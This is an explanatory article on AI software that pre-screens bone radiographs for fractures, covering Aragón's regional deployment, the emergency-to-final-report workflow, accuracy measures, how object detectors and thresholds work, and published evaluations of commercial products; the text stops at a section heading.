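# AI pre-diagnosis of bone lesions in radiology and the radiologist's control of the final report

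## How a bone X-ray is read and where the software comes in

On a bone X-ray, or radiograph, bone looks lighter than the tissue around it because it absorbs more of the beam. A fracture usually shows as a dark line across the bone or a step in its outline. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images, interpret radiographs and sign a report that enters the patient's record. In a growing number of hospitals, software based on artificial intelligence (AI) analyses the image first and produces a *pre-diagnosis*, a result that no doctor has yet confirmed or rejected. This may be a category such as "positive", a box around a suspected fracture or, in some systems, a draft text. Health services that use the software describe it as a support. A doctor still has to check the pre-diagnosis against the image and the patient's situation, and then accept, change or reject it, a step called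 *validation*.

### The deployment in Aragón

The public health service of Aragón, a region in north-eastern Spain, runs a preliminary AI analysis on all bone radiographs except those of the face, skull and neck, Aragón Digital reported. The software flags possible fractures, dislocations and joint effusions (fluid inside a joint). The region's health department says the radiologist remains solely responsible for the definitive diagnosis and validates the findings within the patient's clinical context.

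The project began in September 2024 with a pilot at the Obispo Polanco hospital in Teruel. The region's directorate for digital health ran it with the clinical departments, according to El Periódico de Aragón's *La IA irrumpe con fuerza en la sanidad pública de Aragón* (2026). During 2025 the software analysed 28,703 studies in the Teruel area (a study is one examination, often of several images). A new, integrated tool then went live across the region in stages, starting with Zaragoza and Barbastro at the end of November 2025, followed by Huesca in mid-December and Teruel at the end of December. According to El Español's *La sanidad aragonesa supera los 143.000 estudios analizados con inteligencia artificial*, it processed 143,812 studies between 1 January and 5 May 2026, which works out at about 1,150 a day. In November, Redacción Médica's *Así utiliza Aragón la inteligencia artificial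 en sanidad* (2026) still listed the radiograph reader first among the region's AI systems.

Both newspapers repeat three results from the pilot: about 36% less interpretation time, about 12% better diagnostic accuracy, and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) near 99.6%. Neither explains how these were measured, so it is unclear how many radiographs the pilot covered, whose interpretation time fell, or what counted as the true diagnosis. The 12% is also ambiguous, since accuracy that started at 80% could have risen to 92% or to just under 90%. No published study seems to support the figures, so they are best treated as the health service's own. They may also describe software that the region no longer uses, since Aragón Digital calls the late-2025 tool new and says that Teruel received it too.

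Fernando López, the doctor both newspapers cite in praise of the tool, works in the emergency department of the Miguel Servet hospital in Zaragoza and is not a radiologist. He values the software because it makes clinical decisions safer and helps find lesions that are hard to see at a first assessment. The radiologist signs the report later, often on another day.

### From the image to the final report

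A patient who falls on an outstretched hand may arrive at an emergency department with a swollen wrist. A doctor or nurse examines the patient and requests an X-ray, usually with a line or two about the accident. A radiographer, who operates the X-ray equipment, takes images from at least two angles because a break that is invisible from the front can be clear from the side. The images go to the hospital's picture archive, and any authorised screen in the building can display them.

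The software receives a copy of the X-ray. At the public hospital in Ferrol, in the Spanish region of Galicia, it returns one of four results (positive, negative, doubtful or not assessable) in two to three minutes and marks the suspect area on positive images, according to Metropolitano's *como funciona la inteligencia artificial que usa el sergas en galicia*. Software can also move studies with a suspected abnormality up the queue, as it does in Aragón.

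In practice the result can come too late. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied two Danish emergency departments, in Kolding and Vejle, where the software adds a copy of the radiograph to the end of the series with a red box around any suspected fracture. The copy took 8 minutes on average to appear, with a range of 6 to 23. Part of the delay seems to have come from the archive, because a doctor who already had the image open had to close and reopen it to see the marked copy. Of 56 staff who answered a survey, 21 gave the wait as a reason for sometimes not using the software. Some of them had presumably made up their minds by then or asked a senior colleague.

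The patient's treatment that evening depends on the *initial reading*, the interpretation that staff first act on. In Kolding and Vejle, only emergency staff make this reading. They include doctors of varying experience, medical students, trauma nurses and chiropractic staff. On evenings and weekends, a single radiologist is on call and reports only findings that cannot wait until the next day, which excludes a wrist injury like hers. Unlike someone who sees only the image, the emergency doctor knows exactly where it hurts. If the tender spot lies over the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures are hard to see, the doctor may apply a cast even though the X-ray looks normal. Otherwise, a patient whose X-ray is read as negative probably goes home with a bandage.

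The *final report*, the signed interpretation, comes later. *Radiologic discrepancies in diagnosis of fractures in a Dutch teaching emergency department* (Mattijssen-Horstink, Langeraar and colleagues, 2020) describes the practice at the Canisius-Wilhelmina hospital in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, where radiologists read emergency radiographs within four days of the visit. Emergency doctors there mark each fracture they see with an arrow, and a radiologist who finds an unmarked fracture telephones the emergency department. The second reading comes later largely because most emergency departments in Dutch general hospitals have no radiologist present around the clock, while injured patients keep arriving all evening.

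Many hospitals hold a review meeting between the two readings or alongside the second. In Denmark, this meeting is called the injury conference and takes place every weekday. An orthopaedic doctor and either a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer with extra training in interpreting images) go through all the emergency radiographs and the accompanying notes. In Nijmegen, an emergency physician and a trauma or orthopaedic surgeon meet every weekday morning, and images from Friday to Sunday wait until Monday. The patient with the wrist would therefore have gone the weekend with only the initial reading. Of the fractures that emergency doctors in Nijmegen missed, colleagues found 73% within 24 hours of the visit, the large majority of them at this meeting.

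If the second look contradicts the first, someone may have to call the patient back, but this is rare. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, a study of orthopaedic night shifts, reports 31 recalls among 13,813 trauma patients (0.22%) in the five months before the hospital introduced an AI tool and 27 among 14,842 (0.18%) in the five months after. The difference could easily be due to chance. Missed fractures were the most common reason for recall in both periods. Jul and colleagues likewise found no significant change in how often the injury conference altered a patient's treatment between February 2023, before the software, and the same month in 2024 and 2025.

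Recalling patients can also fail. *Analysis of critical report notification from musculoskeletal radiology* examined the alerts that radiologists at an academic hospital sent when a report needed urgent attention. Missed fractures were the most common cause of bone and joint alerts, and in 20% of those alerts the follow-up action was lost, most often for emergency patients. A report can also go unread when no alert is sent. According to *The additional value of radiology reports in the follow-up of extremity fractures*, the formal report is rarely ready when a trauma surgeon sees a patient at a follow-up visit, and the surgeon does not go back to it afterwards. So although the radiologist's diagnosis is the definitive one in the record, treatment has often started, and sometimes finished, based on someone else's reading of the X-ray.

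### What the report contains

The final report follows a fairly fixed order. It identifies the patient and the examination, restates the clinical question, lists the views and any earlier images used for comparison, describes the findings and ends with a conclusion, sometimes with a recommendation such as a CT scan. For a broken wrist, the findings name the bone, the place of the break, any shift or tilt of the fragments, and whether the fracture line runs into the joint, because the choice between a cast and an operation depends on these details. The red box that software draws around the wrist gives almost none of this information. The report also has to cover the rest of the image, including abnormalities unrelated to the fall.

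The Spanish *lesión* can simply mean an injury, and the *lesiones óseas* in Aragón's announcements are mainly fractures. In the wider sense, a bone lesion is any abnormality of bone that a doctor looks for on an image, including tumours and metastases (deposits of a cancer that began elsewhere in the body). Dislocations and effusions affect joints and so have their own names, but they still matter when looking for fractures. In an injured elbow, an effusion may be the only visible sign of a fracture too fine to see.

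### How often doctors miss fractures, and why

Mattijssen-Horstink and colleagues reviewed six years of records in Nijmegen. The emergency department treated 25,957 fractures, and its doctors missed 289 on radiographs, a rate of 1.1%. *Diagnostic error in the Emergency Department* reports a similar rate of 1.39% for missed diagnoses among patients with minor trauma over six months.

Both figures are probably too low, because each includes only the errors that were noticed. The Nijmegen study relied on staff filling in a complication form, and at the other hospital fewer than half of the emergency patients came back to the outpatient clinic, where someone might have noticed an error. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) instead checked the original radiology reports on 1,006 radiographs.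 According to their later *Correction*, those reports missed 67 findings (6.7% of the radiographs) and described 32 that were not there. Radiologists wrote these reports, some of them specialists and others still in specialist training, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

Missed fractures cluster by body site and time of day. In Nijmegen, the elbow was the most common site of missed fractures in children (28.6%), the foot in adults under 65 (17.2%), and the pelvis and hip in older patients (37.3%). Almost half of the misses occurred between 4 and 9 PM. Many patients also arrive during those hours, but from 5 PM until 3 AM misses were disproportionately common compared with correctly diagnosed fractures. The study suggests crowding and a reluctance to disturb on-call radiologists as possible causes. Junior doctors could also send patients home without a senior colleague looking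 at the image. Fatigue is another plausible cause, though hourly counts cannot separate its effect from that of crowding.

Some fractures are hard to see, such as a hairline break in the scaphoid or an undisplaced one in the hip, but doctors also miss obvious abnormalities. In one of Huhtanen and colleagues' cases, an ankle had several, and a doctor in training missed them all. Readers can miss a second fracture through *satisfaction of search*, when they find the first, feel that the question is answered and stop looking. In 50 further Nijmegen cases, nobody had taken an X-ray at the first visit, often because the injured area had not seemed very sore, so there was no image for software to analyse.

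The radiologist's reading does not catch every missed fracture either. Of the 289 fractures that emergency doctors missed in Nijmegen, the radiologist also missed 94 (32.5%). Because the sample includes only fractures that one doctor had already missed, this is not a radiologist's ordinary error rate, but it does show that the second reader tends to miss the same fractures as the first. Trauma and orthopaedic surgeons, who often saw the patient in person, caught 59 of the 94. Of the 35 that all three missed, twelve were invisible on the original radiograph even in hindsight, and six were a patient's second or third fracture. The Nijmegen study suggests that many of the radiologists' misses came from request forms with too little clinical information. Huhtanen and colleagues show a comparable case, in which a specialist overlooked a shoulder dislocation on the radiograph but the treating doctor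 suspected it on looking at the patient.

Once discovered, 9.3% of the missed fractures in Nijmegen needed surgery and 45.7% needed a cast or brace. Another 38.1% required no change in treatment in the first week, mostly because the emergency doctor had already chosen the right treatment on clinical grounds. The miss rate also fell, from 1.4% in the first three years to 0.8% in the last three. The researchers tentatively attribute this to emergency physicians learning from repeated presentations of their own misses. Anyone who compares a hospital's miss rate before and after it installs software has to allow for such changes over time.

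### How to measure accuracy

Judging whether a reader, human or software, was wrong requires a diagnosis to treat as true. This diagnosis is called the *reference standard* and can come from, for example, a CT scan or the consensus of several experts. If a study uses the radiologist's report as its reference standard and the radiologist missed a fracture, the study will count the software's correct detection of that fracture as a false alarm.

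Four measures can then be calculated from simple counts. The table applies the corrected results of Huhtanen and colleagues (41% of radiographs abnormal, sensitivity 0.86, specificity 0.92) to 100 patients, with counts rounded to whole patients.

| | Lesion present | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports a lesion | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Reader reports no lesion | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

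*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a lesion whom the reader calls positive, here 35 of 41 (85%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without a lesion whom the reader calls negative, here 54 of 59 (92%). A doctor looking at a result needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which the predictive values measure. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct, here 35 of 40 (88%), and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct, here 54 of 60 (90%). Both predictive values change with how common lesions are among the patients, even if the reader's skill stays the same.

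Aragón's 99.6% is a negative predictive value. Taken at face value, it means that 4 in every 1,000 negative results are wrong. About three-quarters of cases in the Danish hospitals had no detected fracture once the software ran around the clock. If a similar share of Aragón's 1,150 daily studies come back negative, three or four patients a day would have a lesion that the software missed, and doctors would have to find it.

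The 99.6% also refers to abnormalities in general, and neither newspaper gives separate figures for fractures, dislocations and effusions. If effusions are uncommon among the patients, software could miss many of them and the overall figure would barely change.

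## How the software produces a pre-diagnosis

Fracture software of the kind used in Aragón is usually an *object detector*, a program that searches an image for items on a fixed list and draws a box around each candidate. One of the most studied is BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, which looks for fractures, dislocations, effusions and focal bone lesions. Its developers built it on Detectron2, an open-source toolkit from Facebook's AI researchers. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures* reports that a Danish competitor, RBfracture, was also built on Detectron2. Developers give a neural network many radiographs on which people have already marked the fractures, rather than writing rules for what a fracture looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes resemble the human markings.

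### What the training labels rest on

Gleamer collected 500,000 radiographs from 22 radiology departments between 2011 and 2023 to develop its commercial software BoneView 2.7, according to Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*. The developers trained the network on 80% of the radiographs and used the rest for checks during development and internal testing.

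Hospital projects work on a smaller scale and describe the labelling in more detail. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taipei project that used 2,079 chest radiographs for its detector, with one emergency physician drawing all the boxes. In *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* (Evans, Chanian and colleagues, 2026), a third-year medical student in Sheffield drew the boxes after an hour's training on the annotation tool. The radiologists' reports already stated where the fractures were, so the student did not have to diagnose anything, and a consultant checked every box. The labels were therefore about as good as the reports, and Evans and colleagues concede that nobody can test the reports' accuracy without an outside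 reference.

A CT scan or an operation can confirm a fracture. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detecting Rib Fractures* compared each radiograph with a CT scan before marking it, and *Scaphoid Fracture Detection and Localization Using Denoising Diffusion Models* used fractures that surgeons had confirmed. However, a CT scan shows breaks that the X-ray may not. In *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning for evaluation of C-spine injury*, a neuroradiologist placed the box at the injured part of the neck even when the radiograph did not clearly show the injury, so some boxes may have contained nothing for a network to learn from. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* that this mismatch between CT and X-ray also makes accuracy figures for spinal fractures harder to interpret.

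Label errors carry over into the finished software. If a radiologist missed a hairline fracture and the label follows the report, training treats that patch as normal bone and lowers the score for similar patches. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes how networks first learn the real patterns in their training data and later fit the errors as well. Scattered errors probably do limited harm in a set of half a million images, but consistent ones are worse. In Nijmegen, radiologists overlooked about a third of the fractures that emergency doctors had already missed, so reports are likely to keep omitting the same difficult types.

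Testing may not reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same kind of report. Huang and colleagues looked at 11 patients in whom their software had marked a rib fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. CT confirmed a fracture in seven, all of whom the main analysis had counted as false alarms. The researchers picked these cases partly because a CT scan existed, so seven in 11 does not show how often such marks are correct in general. *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data* cites a recommendation to test such software against labels from a separate group of annotators where possible.

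Gaps in the training set matter as much as errors. Gleamer's data included few children under two, and BoneView found fewer than half of 75 fractures in 16 children, most of them babies, whom the Sheffield team examined for suspected abuse. The team then labelled 329 examinations with fractures and added an equal number without. It used 526 of the 658 examinations to retrain a single BoneView-type model and the other 132 to test it. The model's sensitivity rose from 44% to 52% and its specificity from 61% to 67%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the test set was small and the margins of error overlap widely.

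### From pixels to scored boxes

Manufacturers do not publish their networks in full, but the general method is public. Faster R-CNN is a good example. Ren, He and colleagues developed this design mostly at Microsoft Research and described it in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). Huang and colleagues used it for their rib detector, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters. *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software* reports that BoneView has the same two-stage structure, although Evans and colleagues note that the commercial product combines several models.

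A *convolutional network* first slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early filters respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, which in a trained fracture detector might include a step in the outline of a bone. The output is a *feature map*, a coarse grid in which each cell summarises one area of the image. In the version by Ren and colleagues, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, then train it further on radiographs.

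Huang and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 512 by 512 pixels. This speeds up the calculation, but they acknowledge that it may hide very subtle breaks in the bone's surface.

A second component, the *region proposal network*, then looks for places worth examining. At each cell of the feature map it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 of them. For each anchor the network calculates a score for how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, along with four numbers that move and stretch the box to fit better. If an anchor has its centre at $x_a$ and a width of $w_a$, the adjusted box has

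$$x = x_a + t_x w_a, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w}$$

where $t_x$ and $t_w$ are two of the four numbers. The other two do the same for the vertical position and the height. Suppose an anchor is 128 pixels wide, its centre lies 300 pixels from the left edge, and the network's output is $t_x = 0.25$ and $t_w = -0.69$. The centre moves to 332 and the width halves to 64.

The expert's boxes enter the calculation during training. The procedure measures how far each anchor overlaps with an expert's box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. An anchor with an overlap above 0.7 counts as an object, as does the best-fitting anchor for each expert box. One with an overlap below 0.3 with every expert box counts as background, and training ignores those in between. The network then changes so as to reduce the total error. In simplified notation, Ren and colleagues define it as

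$$E = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j} S(p_j, y_j) + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{j:\, y_j = 1} B_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the score of anchor $j$, and $y_j$ is its label, 1 for an object and 0 for background. The first sum adds up the penalties $S$ for wrong scores. The second adds up the penalties $B_j$ for badly placed boxes and covers only anchors labelled 1. $M$, $K$ and $\lambda$ balance the two sums.

If the radiologist misses a fracture and draws no box around it, the anchors over it have the label 0 in the first sum, and the penalty for a score $p$ is $-\ln(1-p)$. A score of 0.9 for the fracture gives a penalty of 2.3, compared with about 0.1 for a score of 0.1, so training pushes the network to miss the fracture too.

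Many of the adjusted boxes cover the same spot, so the program keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes its near-duplicates. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, this left about 2,000 boxes per image, and the best 300 went on to the second stage. In that stage, another part of the network uses the features inside each box to calculate a score for every category on the list and for "background", and adjusts the box again.

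Some typical errors follow from this design. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examines BoneView 2.6.0 at a university hospital in Budapest. One patient had broken both bones of the lower leg just below the knee, and the software drew a single box around the two fractures. Gurabi and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which places rectangles and cannot trace outlines. In another patient, the software marked a small, harmless extra bone at the ankle as a fracture. A radiologist can recognise such a bone by its smooth, complete edge. The Taipei detector falsely flagged the edge of a shoulder blade and a bra clasp, both of which can look like a break in a rib.

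### One result for the whole examination

A wrist examination has at least two images, and each may have several boxes or none. BoneView combines these into one result for the examination, according to the copy of its US regulatory summary republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. The software draws a solid box around a region with a high score and a dotted box around one with a middling score. The examination is positive if any image has a solid box, doubtful if there are only dotted boxes, and negative if there are no boxes. A fourth result, "not available", covers images outside the product's approved use.

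A radiologist who sees a suspicious line on the front view looks for it on the side view, and may dismiss it if the side view explains it. Under the highest-score rule, however, a clean second view cannot cancel a box on the first. Every extra image also increases the chance of a false alarm. If 5% of normal images had a false box, and the errors were independent, 14% of normal three-view examinations would have at least one. The real increase is probably smaller, because images of the same wrist tend to share the same confusing features. Other designs analyze all the images in an examination together. The system in *Musculoskeletal radiologist-level performance by using deep learning for detection of scaphoid fractures* accepts any number of images, and its first network locates the scaphoid and identifies the view and which hand is shown.

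The four results in Ferrol correspond to these. The software there accepts bone radiographs from the age of two and chest radiographs from 15. Rocío Vílchez Simó, who directs the hospital's support services, told Metropolitano that it detects only what it was trained for. She gave the example of osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, which it will not find. This is because the detector's second stage can only choose between the categories on its list and background. An X-ray of a thin, fragile but unbroken bone would probably come back as "negative", because no region resembles a fracture, a dislocation or anything else on the list. It would not normally come back as "not assessable", since the body part and the patient's age are within the permitted range.

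### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

The software uses two thresholds to sort the scores into categories. In the version Gurabi and colleagues describe, a score of 90% or more is positive, 50–90% is doubtful and anything below 50% is negative. The three-way result may apply only to fractures, because *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software* reports that BoneView gave a yes or no for dislocations and elbow effusions.

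The lower threshold determines whether a doctor sees a box at all. For three invented patients, each with one suspicious region, the table shows how the result changes when the lower threshold moves and the upper one stays at 90%.

| Patient | Score | Threshold 40% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist | 94% | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| No fracture, unusual bone shape | 62% | Doubtful (false alarm) | Doubtful (false alarm) | Negative |
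| Hairline scaphoid fracture | 41% | Doubtful | Negative (missed) | Negative (missed) |

At a 50% threshold, the software misses one fracture and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 40% catches the scaphoid fracture, and raising it to 70% removes the false alarm. No threshold gets all three patients right, because the healthy patient has a higher score than one of the injured patients. With thousands of patients, lowering the threshold to 40% would also flag many normal regions that scored between 40% and 50%.

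*Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* reports results for a detector of lesions in the jawbone around the roots of teeth. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced false boxes from about 2.5 to about 0.2 per radiograph, but also reduced the share of lesions found from 93.5% to 63.4%. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to make a doctor check a normal area. The manufacturer of a commercial product has usually already chosen the threshold. Salzmann and colleagues, for example, used BoneView with its default thresholds.

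With a "doubtful" category, the software doesn't have to label every case positive or negative, but some cases are left unresolved. *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm* tested networks that separate displaced from undisplaced hip fractures. When the researchers accepted only answers with a score of at least 95%, the accuracy of their combined model rose from 90.6% to 95.4%, but 22.6% of patients were left without a clear answer. Gurabi and colleagues counted all doubtful results as positive, while Salzmann and colleagues kept them separate, so sensitivity figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

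### Why a score of 90% need not mean a 90% chance

A score of 90% means a 90% chance of a fracture only if the software is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of all regions with that score contain a fracture. Software can rank patients very well without being calibrated. For example, if a developer halved every score and every threshold, the ranking and the boxes would stay the same.

Researchers usually test calibration by sorting scores into bands, comparing the average score in each band with the share of cases that were truly positive, and averaging the gaps. *A lightweight region of interest-level adjudication framework with hard-negative mining* reports an average gap of about 8 percentage points for a detector of children's fractures, which fell to 3 after the researchers added a second model and blended the scores. The jawbone detector had a gap of 32 points, and that paper advises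 reading the detector's scores only as a ranking. Scores can also be too low. In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, correct "malignant" results for bone tumours had scores of only 64% to 71%, because the training methods deliberately discouraged extreme values. A score of 70% from one product may therefore be stronger evidence than a score of 90% from another.

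The mix of patients in the training data can cause poor calibration. About half of the radiographs used to train the Taipei detector showed rib fractures, compared with 2.8% of the cases in the emergency department where it later ran. Unless developers correct for this difference, a network trained on data in which fractures are common will tend to give scores that are too high where fractures are rare.

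The hip study by Salzmann and colleagues allows a rough check on BoneView's middle band. It included 197 radiographs with a hip fracture that had not shifted and 197 without a fracture. BoneView classed 14 of these as doubtful, and six of the 14 had a fracture (43%), slightly below the 50–90% expected from the scores. However, half the radiographs in that sample had a fracture. If the software behaved the same way among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a fracture, it would class about three of the 100 and about 37 of the other 900 as doubtful. Only three of those 40 doubtful results, or roughly 8%, would be fractures. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases, but it would be a mistake to tell such a patient that the chance of a fracture is at least 50%.

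### How the result reaches the doctor

A hospital's picture archive is called a *picture archiving and communication system* (PACS). In Budapest, the archive sends trauma radiographs directly to BoneView and receives the results. According to Innolitics, the software can run on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and it returns a summary table and the annotated images. As in Kolding and Vejle, the hospital in *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* attaches the result to a copy of the radiograph, which any doctor involved in the patient's care can open.

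The calculation takes little time. The Taipei system needed a median of 10.6 seconds per image, compared with two to three minutes in Ferrol and an average of 8 minutes in the two Danish emergency departments. These are different systems, but the gap suggests that most of the delay comes from moving, queuing and displaying files. If so, a faster neural network would do little to get the result to emergency doctors before they close the image.

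The connection can also fail. An overloaded graphics processor stopped the Taipei system for 14 days, during which 3,610 studies went without a real-time result. No patient was affected, because the doctors there could not see the output. In routine use, doctors could mistake a missing result for a negative one. The BoneView version in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for paediatric fracture detection* adds a marked copy of the image when its score passes a set threshold. If a hospital displayed only those copies, a missing one could mean either that the software found nothing or that it never received the image. A summary table with an explicit "negative" removes this ambiguity.

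### A mark, a priority flag and a draft report

Announcements about AI in radiology often treat three different products as one. One is the *mark*, a box on the image that shows a location for a doctor to check. Gleamer's *BoneView® 510(k) Summary* (2022), which the company prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, places BoneView in this category, as software for computer-assisted detection and diagnosis of fractures.

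A *priority flag* changes the order in which radiologists read studies. According to Grand Challenge's *BoneView*, a catalogue entry with information from the manufacturer, the product can sort the worklist by its "pre-diagnosis" labels so that positive studies come first. The flag can be right even when the software marks the wrong spot. If it draws a box around a harmless extra bone and overlooks a real fracture nearby, the patient still moves up the queue, and the radiologist may find the fracture. An error is harder to notice when the software misses a fracture and flags nothing. That patient falls behind everyone with a positive result and waits longer than they would without the sorting, even though no doctor has judged the image normal.

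A *draft report* consists of sentences that a radiologist could sign. Boxes and scores are not enough to produce one, so another program has to write the text, either by filling in a template or by using a language model. A draft report also takes more work to check than boxes and scores, because a phrase such as "no dislocation" refers to no particular box, and the radiologist has to examine every joint in the image to confirm it.

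A language model's stated confidence also differs from a detector's score, because the model generates it as text. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* had three general-purpose models from 2024 judge whether children's wrist radiographs showed a fracture and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a rating of 90 for 99.4% of the images. None of the three gave meaningfully higher ratings to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to test that before printing such a figure beside a draft.

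## How accurate the software is on its own

Standalone accuracy is how often the software is right when no human alters its output. Researchers usually measure it by running a product over stored X-rays and comparing each result with a reference standard. For fractures, commercial products had sensitivities of 61% to 97% in recent studies. The sensitivity of a single product, Radiobotics' RBfracture, ranged from 61% to 90% across studies, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in patients and study methods.

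### Fractures in emergency patients

University hospitals in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam each tested RBfracture on 500 consecutive patients aged 21 or over with a suspected fracture of a limb or the pelvis. Hand-picked sets of patients tend to contain too many fractures, and too many obvious ones, which consecutive selection helps avoid. The results appeared in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% across the hospitals, and specificity from 93% to 96%, according to *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

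AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* describes how the study established the true diagnosis. A musculoskeletal radiologist reviewed the X-rays along with the referral notes, the original report and the reports of any CT or MRI scan within two weeks. A reader from each hospital then did the same without seeing the first reader's marks, and an experienced radiologist settled disagreements.

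For the wrist, hand and fingers, sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. The cause is unclear. Van Der Zwart and colleagues (2025), who presented the same data at a congress, advise hospitals to test the software locally. The study is not fully independent, since one researcher sits on a Radiobotics advisory board and *Protocol for the AutoRayValid-RBfracture Study* (Ruitenbeek, Egnell and colleagues) lists company staff among its authors.

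Bruun and Müller tested a commercial fracture detector on 2,783 consecutive patients at seven Danish hospitals, 34% of whom had a fracture. Its sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 88%, measured against the clinical report, which drew on the assessments of an emergency doctor, a senior orthopaedic surgeon and a radiology expert.

*From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) compared RBfracture with the radiologists' reports on 2,054 limb examinations at Kettering General Hospital in England. The software found 509 of the 563 fractures in the reports (90%) and correctly classified 1,433 of the other 1,491 examinations as negative (96%). The researchers declare no conflicts of interest.

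Luiken, Lemke and colleagues (2025) found much lower figures in Munich. In *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures*, they tested three products on images from the same 1,037 adults. Sensitivity was 79.5% for Rayvolve (from the French company AZmed), 75.6% for BoneView and 60.9% for RBfracture, with specificity between 90% and 94%. They took the radiologist's report as the true diagnosis, corrected by a CT scan where one existed.

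Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a fracture. In Munich, 29.6% of patients had a fracture but only 13.7% had an acute one, so more than half of those with a fracture had only older breaks. A box around a healed fracture could therefore count as correct in Munich but counted as a false alarm in Kettering.

Rib fractures are harder for the software to detect than limb fractures. Huang and colleagues' Taipei detector found 89.5% of the patients with a rib fracture in the researchers' own test set. In the hospital's emergency department, where it analysed 23,251 studies from 20,908 visits in three months, its sensitivity was 74.5% and its specificity 93.3%. Only 24.2% of its positive results were correct, or about three false alarms for every fracture it found.

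### Typical errors

The software tends to miss the same kinds of fracture that doctors miss. In Kettering, 50 of the 54 missed fractures were subtle or barely displaced, and the wrist and hand were the most common site. The software made fewer errors on large bones such as the femur.

The software is particularly weak on small, irregular bones. In the Danish hospitals, it found 75% of fractures of the triquetrum, a wrist bone, and 53% of those of the talus, in the ankle. It found none in the medial cuneiform, a bone in the middle of the foot. These figures come from very few patients (for the cuneiform, the margin of error runs from 0% to 60%), but the pattern fits what Kettering found. On an X-ray, these bones overlap and have uneven outlines, so a fine break is probably hard to tell from a normal edge.

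In Kettering, 53 of 58 false alarms came from worn joints, implants or growth plates, the strips of cartilage where a child's bones lengthen. A growth plate shows as a dark line across the bone, much like a fracture. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* (Calleja, Muscat and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which specificity was 97.1% for children's lower legs and 92.9% for their forearms, but only 63.7% for their elbows. A child's elbow has several growth centres, which appear at different ages.

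Plaster casts also cause false alarms. Another study in that review, which looked at children's elbows, found a specificity of 95.5% without a cast and 54.5% with one. Several of the 11 studies identified by Calleja and colleagues excluded patients with casts, so their figures may not apply to follow-up X-rays.

An old fracture lowers specificity almost as much. Among the Danish patients with an old fracture, specificity was 57%, so the software raised a false alarm in 43 of every 100 who had no new fracture. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) also found a marked drop in specificity for hips and pelvises with old fractures. A healed break can leave a step or a thickened edge in the bone. A radiologist can look at an earlier X-ray and check whether the spot is sore, but a detector that receives only today's images can't. Al Hajaj and colleagues suggest giving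 the software earlier images and clinical details.

Harmless extra bones like the one BoneView mistook for a fracture in Budapest are not rare. *Diagnostic Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Software* (2025) found anatomical variants in 12.6% of 792 adult emergency patients in Madrid. The most common was the fabella, a small bone behind the knee, followed by extra bones in the ankle and foot.

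The data from Al Hajaj and colleagues can't show what happens when a hospital overlooks a fracture. The radiologist's report was the reference standard, so the radiologist had reported every fracture the software missed. Of the 54 patients with these fractures, 33 needed a fracture clinic and three needed admission, which shows how serious the injuries were. Al Hajaj and colleagues overstate their data when they conclude from these figures that missed fractures did more harm than false alarms. Six patients with false alarms were also admitted, possibly for reasons unrelated to the software.

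### Why one study reports 97%

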